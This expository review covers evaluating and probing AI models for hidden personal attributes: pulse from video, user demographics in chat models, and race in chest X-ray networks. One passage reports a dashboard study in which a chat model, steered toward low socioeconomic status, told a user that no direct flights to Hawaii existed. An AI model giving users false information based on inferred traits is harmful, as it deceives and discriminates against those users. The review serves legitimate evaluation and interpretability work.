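A sensor on a finger or wrist records the same pulse wave that a camera picks up from the face, but much more cleanly. Researchers have given such waves to general models as plots or numbers. These tests cover only the last step of reading a pulse from video, which is turning the wave into a heart rate or a diagnosis. They leave out the hard part, which is finding the skin and separating a tiny colour change from movement and noise.

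For *PhysioBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 61.4 million questions about heart, pulse, brain and sleep recordings from 22 public datasets. They tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a sample of the questions, without training them on the benchmark. Vision-language models received each signal as a plot, and models designed for time series received it as numbers. Text-only models received the question and the possible answers but no signal, so they serve as a control. The best model scored 0.376 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones. Choosing at random would score 0.363.

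On some questions, a model can score well above random by always giving the same answer. For questions about whether a pulse signal shows an abnormally slow heart rate, random answers would score 0.377. It follows that about 95% of the correct answers are "no", and that a model that always answered "no" would score 0.486. Four models scored exactly 0.486, and one of them had never received the signal. On abnormally fast heart rates, the two best vision-language models scored about 0.53, compared with 0.45 for always answering "no", so they may have got a little information from the plots. The signals contained far more, since encoders trained on pulse recordings, with a small classifier added for each task, scored up to 0.75 on the pulse questions as a whole.

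Much stronger general models do better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-LM*, trained a specialised model on about 73,700 hours of contact-sensor recordings and compared it with general models on 30-second stretches of signal from three hospital datasets. These are the mean absolute errors for heart rate, in beats per minute:

| Model | Emergency department | Intensive care | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
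| GPT-5.6-luna | 10.1 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 11.2 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6-sol | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| PPG-LM (specialised) | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

GPT-6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to a purpose-built model on heart rate but were further behind on blood pressure and on judging signal quality. GPT-6-luna and GPT-6-sol, two models of the same generation, differed by a factor of about two, so an evaluator should not assume that a result for one model holds for others in its family.

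The comparison has some gaps. The error figures include only answers that contained a usable number, and the results have no baseline that predicts the average heart rate for every patient. The interpretation also depends on whether the models could run code, because counting peaks in thousands of numbers is hard for a language model to do in text but trivial with a short program.

In *SleepLM*, Xu, Shuai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe overnight sleep recordings in words. They withheld the measured heart rate from its input, and the model still estimated it with an average error of 1.97 beats per minute. This may not be a hidden inference, because the recordings also include an electrocardiogram, which shows the electrical signal of every heartbeat. If that channel stayed in the input, the model could estimate the heart rate from those beats. The model was also trained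 to produce this estimate, since the descriptions it learned to write included the average heart rate.

Xu and colleagues also gave the recordings to Gemini 2.5 Pro as tables of numbers, and its error on heart rate was 2.01, compared with 9.42 for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini was close to chance at identifying sleep stages from the same data. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models can extract and manipulate explicit numbers but struggle to interpret the underlying signals. If a table contained a heart-rate column, Gemini could read and average the values without inferring heart rate from the signal.

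Turning a clean wave into a heart rate is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle for the strongest general models. If such a model fails on a face video, the more likely causes are that the frame rate is too low, as it is at Gemini's default of one frame per second, or that the model's visual processing discards the colour change.

### By writing code

A model can avoid both of those problems if it can run programs on the original file. Lu and colleagues demonstrated part of this with GPT-4V in 2024. They extracted the colour changes from a face video themselves, so GPT-4V worked only from the resulting signal. The model wrote Python code to process and plot the signal, used the error messages to fix several errors, and arrived at a heart rate. Lu and colleagues describe the result as accurate, but this was a single demonstration and they gave no error figure.

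A model with a code tool could in principle do the rest as well, since POS is a published method and open software for the whole task already exists. Its program can also read all 30 frames per second from the file, even if the model itself sees only one per second. Researchers have not yet published measurements of how often current models succeed at this, or on what kinds of recordings.

This is why an evaluator should test the whole system. Besides the model's trained weights, the system includes the software that selects frames, the tools the model can call, the files and packages those tools can reach, the developer's instructions and the limits on time and cost. Suppose a developer uses the same model in a chat app that samples one frame per second and in a coding assistant that can open uploaded files. The coding assistant may be able to report a caller's pulse when the chat app cannot.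 The statement "the model cannot read a pulse" would therefore be misleading without a description of the set-up tested.

A model that can read the pulse with tools may not encode it, so a probe might find nothing even though users can easily obtain the pulse. An evaluator can check whether the answer depends on the code tool by running the same videos with and without it.

The remedies also differ, because lowering the frame rate of the visual input does not stop a program that reads the file directly. The developer could instead restrict access to the file or search the record of tool calls for programs that extract a pulse. This search would produce some false alarms, because people also average the colours in a video for harmless reasons, such as correcting a flickering light. If the model's weights are open, users choose the tools and the developer cannot enforce either remedy.

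A competent programmer can already measure a pulse from a video with free software, so any model that writes good code will have the ability. This is a reasonable argument against treating every such result as alarming. But the software is of little use to someone who has never heard of it, and a user who can ask a system "how fast is her heart beating?" doesn't need to know about it. A useful evaluation would therefore record how much help the user had to give. A system that needs the name of the algorithm and three corrections poses a smaller risk than one that answers a casual question, and a system that measures the pulse without being asked would be more worrying still.

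The ability also remains unintended, because it can follow from a general skill at writing code without any developer having aimed for it.

### A test that would settle it

Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by filming 60 volunteers twice, once after sitting quietly and once after climbing stairs, while a chest strap records their heart rate. The recordings have to be new so that they can't be in the model's training data. At first, they should also be short, well lit and lightly compressed to give the model a fair chance. Running POS and a trained pulse network on the same files would confirm that the pulse is present in them.

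The range of heart rates determines how well a model could do by guessing the average every time. If everyone's pulse lies between 60 and 90 and the values are evenly spread, always answering 75 gives an average error of 7.5 beats per minute. If they are evenly spread between 50 and 130, the best constant answer is 90, with an average error of 20. An average error of 7 would therefore be almost no evidence that a model can read the pulse in the first group, but considerable evidence in the second. The researchers should choose the constant using other people's recordings, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from the test data, and should report how often the model declines to answer.

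A simple second measure is to show the model both clips of one volunteer, in random order, and ask in which one the heart beats faster. A model that guesses will be right about 30 times out of 60, and will get 39 or more right less than 2% of the time. Because both clips show the same person, the model can't rely on differences in age or build, but it can still use obvious signs of exertion, since a person who has just climbed stairs may be flushed and breathing hard.

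Researchers can control for that clue by altering the clips. Putting the frames in random order keeps the flushed cheeks but destroys the rhythm. Another option is to turn the clips into deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. Seibold and colleagues found in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025) that deepfakes can carry over the pulse of the original video, so the face changes while the pulse stays much the same. This is a problem for detection methods that treat a missing pulse as the sign of a fake. It also means that a correct reading may belong to someone other than the person on screen. The researchers would still have to measure the pulse in each deepfake, because some software may preserve it poorly.

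| Version of the clip | Answers from a model that reads the pulse | Answers from a model that guesses from appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Follow the chest strap | Follow visible signs of effort, age or fitness |
| Same frames in random order | Lose most of their accuracy | Stay about the same |
| One still frame | No better than the baseline from the pulse alone | Stay about the same |
| Deepfake with another face and the same pulse | Stay about the same | Shift with the new face |

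Editing the pulse and leaving the face alone would be a further check.

The researchers should run all of this at the default frame rate and at the highest rate the interface allows, with the code tool off and then on. They should also give the model a plot of the pulse wave from the same clips. A model that reads the plot correctly but fails on the video has trouble detecting the pulse, while one that fails on both may not be able to count beats at all. The researchers also need to word the question in several ways, including some that explain the method, because a single plain question tests what a casual user would get rather than the best the model can do.

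A clear success with the tool off would be the first direct evidence that a general model can read a pulse from a face. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the embeddings might still contain pulse information that further questions to the model would not reveal.

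## Probes that look for an attribute inside a model

A model that cannot state a person's pulse may still encode it internally. To check, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that estimates the attribute from the frozen model's embeddings. Because the probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, it can detect information that the model refuses to state or was never trained to put into words. The method requires access to the embeddings, which only the developer has unless the weights are public. Probes take little compute to train, but it is easy to misinterpret both positive and negative results.

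### Building a probe for heart rate

The simplest probe is linear. Suppose that a video encoder turns a clip into a list of numbers, h. A linear probe estimates the heart rate as

ŷ = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. If h is (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), w is (5, 20, −10) and b is 40, the estimate is 1 + 30 + 4 + 40, or 75 beats per minute. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

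Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ·|w|²

over a set of clips with measured heart rates y. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise. For a yes-or-no attribute, the probe passes the same sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can learn more complicated relationships.

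An encoder has many layers, and each produces its own embeddings. An evaluator can train a probe on each layer, choose the best one with a set of validation clips, and report its error on a third set used for neither step. The validation score would exaggerate the result, because the best of a few hundred probes will look good partly by luck. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), a study of what video encoders represent about physical events, shows current practice. It uses one linear probe for every layer, 20 combinations of training settings, and five-fold cross-validation that keeps related clips in the same fold.

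The encoder also produces separate numbers for each moment and each patch of the picture. With 8 time steps, 196 patches and 1,024 numbers for each, one clip yields about 1.6 million numbers. A linear probe with that many weights could fit any set of heart rates for a few hundred clips, so evaluators usually average the numbers. Averaging over patches does little harm if the face fills most of the picture, because the whole face changes colour almost together. Averaging over time is riskier because, if the encoder treats each frame separately, it discards the order of the frames and with it almost all information about the rhythm. If the encoder compares frames before the averaging, its output may already reflect the speed of the rhythm, and this information can survive.

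The test clips must show people who do not appear in the training clips. Researchers often cut the UBFC-rPPG recordings of 42 people into several hundred clips of a few seconds each. If an evaluator split those clips at random, nearly every test clip would show the same person in the same minute as some training clip. A probe could then recognise the face or the room and return the heart rate that went with it in training.

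Two further baselines help to interpret a probe's success. One is an untrained encoder, with the same structure but random weights. Random weights can preserve much of the information in the input. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced the weights of the language model ELMo with random ones everywhere above its word layer. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. If a probe could predict heart rate equally well from an untrained video encoder, the trained encoder's embeddings would still contain the pulse, but not because of training.

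The other baseline is a linear probe on the raw pixels, which must fail even on a perfect recording. Suppose a clip shows someone with a pulse of 72 beats per minute, and the probe receives the average skin colour in each frame. An equally likely clip starts half a beat later, so every deviation from the average colour has the opposite sign. If the probe adds some amount to its constant term b for one clip, it subtracts the same amount for the other. Its estimates therefore average b at every heart rate, and it can do no better than always answering b. A linear probe that succeeds on embeddings therefore shows that the encoder has done part of the calculation. For a fairer comparison, the evaluator can also train a probe on the strength of each frequency in the skin colour, which shows how much a simple method can recover about the pulse.

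### What probes of video and sound encoders have found

In *Self-supervised Representation Learning Framework for Remote Physiological Measurement Using Spatiotemporal Augmentation Loss*, Wang, Ahn and Kim (2021) trained linear probes to estimate heart rate from averaged features of small video encoders. They used five-second clips and tested the probes on people who were not in the training data. They compared their training method, SLF-RPM, which aims to preserve the pulse, with three general methods for learning from unlabelled video. The table gives the mean absolute error in beats per minute, followed in brackets by the correlation between estimated and true heart rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

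| Training method | MAHNOB-HCI | VIPL-HR-V2 | UBFC-rPPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPC | 9.2 (−0.35) | 14.1 (−0.45) | 10.6 (−0.32) |
| MemDPC | 8.2 (0.45) | 13.7 (0.13) | 10.9 (0.25) |
| SeCo | 7.0 (0.67) | 13.3 (0.23) | 9.8 (0.58) |
| SLF-RPM | 3.6 (0.92) | 12.6 (0.32) | 8.4 (0.70) |

The pulse was certainly present in UBFC-rPPG, since the classical method POS measured it with an error of about 4, but the probes on the general methods had errors of about 10. SeCo's correlations suggest that a general method can retain some information related to the pulse. However, MAHNOB-HCI has only 27 people, so the correlation there depends on very few test faces. DPC's negative correlations can't reflect useful information about the pulse, so they show how unstable this measure can be.

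One likely reason for the weak results is that common training methods teach an encoder to ignore colour. They randomly alter a picture's colours and train the encoder to produce similar embeddings for each version, which helps it recognise a dog in any light. When Wang and colleagues varied the alterations in their own method, the heart-rate error was 6.7 with random cropping and 10.7 with pictures randomly turned grey. They also found that an encoder first trained to recognise actions in the Kinetics-700 dataset, then fine-tuned to estimate heart rate, did slightly worse than one that started from random weights.

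Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *rPPG-MAE*, made the task easier by doing the first steps of pulse measurement in software, which found the face and averaged the colour of each region. The encoder received a picture in which each row showed how one region's colour changed over time. Linear probes on encoders trained with four common methods still had errors between 8.4 and 9.3 beats per minute and correlations between 0.04 and 0.14. A probe on an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, had an error of 8.9 and a correlation of 0.28, so its estimates could explain at most about 8% of the variation in heart rate (the square of the correlation).

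An error of about 9 with a correlation of 0.04 is probably no better than giving everyone the same answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that some plausible-looking error figures in their experiments come from lucky guessing. Their own encoder, trained on such pictures of faces, reached an error of 7.8 and a correlation of 0.48.

Heart rate is easier to estimate from a sound encoder when the heartbeat is audible. *Foundation Model Hidden Representations for Heart Rate Estimation from Auscultation* (2025) tests each layer of six audio encoders, including the speech models HuBERT and Whisper, on recordings of heart sounds. One of the six, a version of the audio model CLAP that the researchers trained themselves, gave a lower error than conventional acoustic features. This shows that an encoder built for general sound can make heart rate easy to read from a suitable recording, but it provides little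 evidence about whether an ordinary voice recording reveals it.

These experiments suggest that a general encoder may lose most of the pulse signal, or keep it in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly. None of them probed a current multimodal model with face video.

### From a successful probe to an ability

Suppose an evaluator does find a probe that works. It is tempting to conclude that the model can infer the pulse, but that conclusion needs four premises:

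1. The probe predicts the heart rates of new people better than a guess would.
2. The embeddings supply the answer, so the probe has not worked it out for itself.
3. The probe reads the pulse and not something that varies with it.
4. The model can extract whatever the probe can extract.

A split by person, a constant-guess baseline and a correlation are enough to check the claim about new people. The others take more work.

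A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, so Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from meaningful structure in the embeddings. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its ELMo embedding. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

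| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech but far better at memorising random ones. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to keep neural networks from fitting noise, did not reliably help.

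To apply this control to the pulse, an evaluator could assign a random heart rate to each person instead of a random label to each word, then train the probe on some of each person's clips and test it on the others. A high score would mean that the probe recognises faces. In the real test, splitting the clips by person already prevents this from helping the probe, because nobody appears in both the training and test clips. But a powerful probe could still learn the general rule for turning a colour wave into a heart rate. Random labels don't detect that, because they follow no rule that the probe could learn.

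Other researchers have criticised control tasks on similar grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has a single label in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on a control task, and argues that some of that score may come from the representations, so it does not measure the probe alone. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes, but a probe that reads something correlated with the property would also have high selectivity, so a high value proves less than researchers sometimes suppose. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

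A probe might detect something correlated with an attribute instead of the attribute itself. A heart-rate probe, for example, might respond to flushed cheeks, heavy breathing or age. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to check. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else about the state does. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

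An evaluator could do the same with visible exertion by grouping clips in which people look equally exerted, shuffling the measured heart rates within each group, and training a second probe on the shuffled values. That probe can learn that people who look more exerted tend to have faster heart rates, but not how heart rates differ among people who look equally exerted. If the probe trained on the real values does no better, it is probably relying on visible exertion. The method works only for correlates that the evaluator has thought of.

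Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a more general way to interpret a score. He compares it with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (R² of probe − R² of floor) / (R² of ceiling − R² of floor)

R² is the share of the variation in the attribute that the predictions explain. Suppose that, for heart rate, predictions from a still frame have an R² of 0.3, those from a trained pulse network have 0.9, and those from the probe have 0.6. The probe then covers half the gap between the still frame and the pulse network. If the still frame's R² were 0.55, the same probe score would cover only a seventh of the gap.

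Garg applied this to a claim that the language model Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Counts of the letter combinations in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.61 worldwide, but the published probes still explained most of the remaining variance. For places within New York City, the letter counts did about as well as the probes.

The fourth premise, that the model can extract whatever the probe can, is the weakest. A probe is a separate component that is trained on the correct answers, and the model may have nothing equivalent. How hard the information is to extract gives some indication of whether later layers could use it.

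### How hard the information is to extract

Accuracy ignores difficulty. Two probes can finish with the same score although one needed 100 examples and the other needed thousands. Voita and Titov measure this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the embeddings, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to predict the next block, train again on everything so far, and continue. The total message has this length in bits:

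L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | embeddings, probe trained so far)

K is the number of possible labels, and t₁ is the size of the first block. A label takes few bits to encode if the probe gave it a high probability. It takes 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.3 bits at 0.81.

Suppose 800 clips each have the label "fast pulse" or "slow pulse", and the two are equally common. Without a probe, the labels cost 800 bits. The table compares two encoders whose probes become equally good by the last block:

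| Block | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 clips, no probe yet | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Next 200 | 80 | 160 |
| Last 400 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 350 | 480 |

Encoder A has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples to learn the attribute. All images of the same person should go in one block, so that the probe's accuracy on the next block isn't inflated by earlier training on the same people.

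Voita and Titov tested code length on the control task from Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels always had the shorter code. Code length also separated trained from random weights more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech, accuracy differed by 2 points between the trained and random models, while the code length was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

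Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define what a limited observer can get from data. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log f(y | x) that any predictor f in V achieves, and H_V(Y | nothing) is the lowest average when f is not given X. In the example with two equally common labels, the lowest average without the embeddings is 1 bit per clip. If the best linear probe reduces this to 0.3 bits, the embeddings contain 0.7 bits of linearly usable information. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. When V contains linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it equals R²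 multiplied by the variance of Y, so the R² of a linear heart-rate probe is a measure of usable information.

Processing can increase usable information without violating the data-processing inequality, because that inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a linear probe gets nothing about heart rate from raw skin colours, but it can get a lot once an encoder has calculated how strong each frequency is. The encoder puts information that was already there into a form that a simpler observer can use.

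This narrows the gap between what a probe can extract and what the model can extract, but doesn't close it. Ideally V would contain exactly the functions that the model's later layers can compute, but nobody knows how to specify that set. Researchers use linear probes by convention. Information that a linear probe finds with few examples is more likely to be usable by the next layer than information that takes a large network and thousands of labels to find. Even when a linear probe needs few examples, it shows only that the model encodes the pulse, not that the model can state it or uses it in other tasks.

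### When a probe fails

The reverse argument, that information is absent because a probe did not find it, is just as unreliable, since the probe may have been on the wrong layer. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) reports that phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, were easiest to read from a speech model's fifth layer after 250,000 training updates but from its ninth after 500,000. A layer that worked for one version of a model may be a poor choice for the next. Linear and non-linear probes worked best on the same layer in both cases, so a quick linear search over all layers is a reasonable start.

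Averaging over time can also remove a rhythm that the separate frames still contain. A linear probe can miss information that is fully present but encoded nonlinearly. For example, a linear heart-rate probe would fail on an encoder that preserved the skin's colour wave perfectly, for the same reason that it fails on raw colours. An evaluator can instead train the probe to predict the height of the pulse wave at each moment, which can be a linear function of the colour, and then find the strongest frequency in the probe's output.

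The choice of labels also matters, because a probe can miss information that a model represents in different terms. The model Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. According to Garg, a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored only 0.74, less than simple features of the moves. When researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe scored 0.99.

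Too little training data can also hide a signal. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder to estimate heart rate from labelled VIPL-HR recordings, without first training it on unlabelled faces. With 10% or 20% of the training data, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.05 with the true heart rates. With half of the data, the correlation rose to 0.49. Training a whole encoder takes more examples than training a probe, but an evaluator with a few dozen volunteers could similarly conclude that a signal is absent when the probe just had too few labels to find it.

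The same experiments show how hard it is to tell where an ability comes from. The probe's correlation was 0.28 with the ImageNet encoder frozen, and rose to 0.58 when Liu and colleagues trained the encoder too. The frozen embeddings may have contained information that the linear probe couldn't use, or the encoder may have learned to keep the signal during the further training.

If a probe fails to detect a pulse, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by amplifying the pulse's colour change in the test videos, for example by a factor of 20, and running the same procedure again. If the probe still fails, the layer, the averaging or the probe itself may be at fault. If it succeeds only on the amplified videos, the procedure works, and the encoder probably loses or obscures a pulse of natural strength. Lowering the amplification step by step would show roughly how strong the colour change must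 be for the probe to detect it.

### Age, gender, education and income in a chat model

The best-known probes for personal attributes work on text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no large set of reliably labeled real conversations, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations in which the user played an assigned role, such as an older adult or a person with a low income.

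After each conversation, they added the beginning of a sentence in which the chatbot gives its estimate of the user's age or another attribute. They trained linear probes on the 5,120 numbers that the model produced at the last word of this addition. On held-out conversations, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. Probes on the end of the user's last message, with nothing added, were nearly as accurate, at 91% to 96%, which suggests that the model does not need the added words to prompt the inference.

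Chen and colleagues built these probes into TalkTuner, a dashboard where users can see and change the model's current estimates about them. When the researchers set the model's internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there were none.

They argue that the probes rely on more than the raw text, because accuracy generally rises in deeper layers. Garg tested this by training a classifier on short sequences in the conversations, without using LLaMa2Chat. It scored between 92% and 98%, and every published score for the probes with the added sentence fell within the classifier's margin of error. The original study had already found that GPT-4 could not reliably judge a user's education unless the conversation stated it, yet the education probe was 96% accurate. This may be because the role-playing models left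 traces in their wording that a classifier can learn.

The finding that the model encodes the attributes still holds, because its activations contain them. The stronger claim that the model has formed a picture of its user loses support, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute. Garg points out that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out the stronger claim.

Later tests used more natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that contained explicit cues about the user, then tested them on real chats. On three open models, the macro-F1 score fell from 0.98 or 0.99 to about 0.4. Probes trained on real chats from the start scored about 0.7. The labels for the real chats were the models' own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so these scores measure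 how well a probe predicts the model's guess, which may be wrong. Predicting that guess is useful for studying why a model treats a user in a certain way, but not for measuring how much the model reveals about the real person.

The best evidence about real users comes from Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using about 34,500 English conversations whose users had reported their age, education and other attributes. In some later layers, the probes predicted nearly all the attributes better than the baselines did, but still not well.

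| Test | Conversations | Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Written by models in assigned roles | The assigned role | 94–98% accuracy |
| Garg, text classifier only | The same | The assigned role | 92–98% accuracy |
| Holmov and colleagues, probes trained on explicit cues | Real chats | The model's own guess | Macro-F1 of about 0.4 |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, all groups | Written by people | The authors' own reports | Macro-F1 of at most about 0.4 |
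| Neplenbroek and colleagues, two balanced groups | Written by people | The authors' own reports | Macro-F1 of at most about 0.7 |

The studies used different models, attributes and measures, so the size of the gap between 98% and 0.4 means little. But the drop within the tests by Holmov and colleagues, where the models stayed the same, shows that probe results depend heavily on the conversations used. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe rarely write the way a language model does when it imitates someone their age. An evaluator who probes for pulse faces the same problem if the training videos show people at rest and after exercise in a bright laboratory, but the real inputs are dim video calls. Neplenbroek and colleagues used single conversations and fairly small models, so a larger model with months of a user's chats might encode much more.

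### The need for labels

To build a probe, researchers must first suspect that the model represents an attribute, and they need examples for which the answer is known. They can get these for heart rate by recording people who wear a sensor, and for income by asking people or making up fictional ones. The categories used to label the examples limit what the probe can find. Chen and colleagues at first included non-binary users, but removed the category because gender identity and sexual orientation were confused in the generated conversations. Their gender probes therefore distinguish only male from female, though the model may represent more than that.

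Researchers who label a probe's training data with the model's own guesses don't need to know the truth about each user, but they still have to list the attributes and the possible answers. Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes. If a video model's embeddings contained early signs of a neurological disease, a heart-rate probe would not reveal them. A researcher would first have to suspect that the signs were there, and then find videos of people with and without the diagnosis.

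## Tests of whether a model uses what it encodes

To find out whether a model uses a pulse it encodes when, for example, it rates a job interview, an evaluator has to change the information and see whether the output changes. No published study seems to have done this for the pulse in a general multimodal model. The closest work is in medicine, where researchers have asked whether models that diagnose disease from X-rays rely on the patient's race.

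### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections and smaller sets of CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and it stayed above 0.91 when they tested a network on a collection other than the one it was trained on. Radiologists generally believe they cannot see race in such images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested this belief with three radiologists and 480 chest X-rays, and a linear probe on a vision-language model predicted race better than they did.

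Gichoya and colleagues then looked for simple explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Damaging the images did not remove the signal either:

- A filter that kept only fine texture made the pictures unrecognisable as X-rays to the radiologists on the team, but the networks still predicted race well.
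- Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance.
- In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole.
- Blurring had a larger effect, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72.

A developer therefore cannot remove racial information from the images by deleting one region or one kind of detail. But these networks learned from race labels, so their success shows that the images contain this information, not that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on it.

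### What the race signal consists of

The networks may have detected differences in how hospitals take X-rays as well as differences between bodies. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each image to the number of pixels at each grey level. These counts alone were enough to identify race. Grey levels depend on the patient's tissue, the machine and its settings.

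*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links race recognition to the settings used to take the X-ray, and reports that correcting for them reduced bias in diagnosis. The patient's position is one important factor. Staff X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different image from an X-ray of a standing patient. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, a network can use signs of the portable machine as a clue to race.

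Gichoya and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that networks predict race from how images are taken, because prediction also worked in networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. But one hospital can still use different positions and exposure settings for different patients. A network could also combine clues from the body and the imaging procedure.

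Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested whether preparing the images differently would reduce the signal. They trained disease models on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, then trained a race classifier on each frozen model. One method blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, another cropped the picture to a box around the lungs, and a third (CLAHE) evened out local contrast. These are the results on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford:

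| Preparation | Race AUC | Diagnostic AUC | Average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Blacking out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial encoding without harming diagnosis. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the race AUC on new images from MIMIC-CXR was about 0.64 with or without cropping. Cropping may have made the race classifier transfer less well between hospitals without removing much racial information from the embeddings. Blacking out the surroundings reduced the race AUC most, but it did not shrink the difference in diagnostic accuracy between groups.

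### Disease models and the limits of probing

Concern that models use the racial information they encode grew after *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* reported that models wrongly declared patients healthy more often in some groups, including Black patients. A model's ability to recognise race might contribute to its higher error rate for one race, but finding both in the same model doesn't show that one causes the other.

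Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined that connection. They first repeated a test that Gichoya and colleagues had also used, which trains a new race classifier on the last layer of a frozen disease model. They then applied it to models that could not have learned about race from a varied group of patients:

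| Frozen model | Race AUC (White, Asian, Black) |
|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on White patients only | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 |
| Model trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 |

The probe gave practically the same result on a model that had never been trained on X-rays as on the disease model. It can therefore detect race from features that are useful for describing images in general, and its success is little evidence of what the disease model learned from its disease training.

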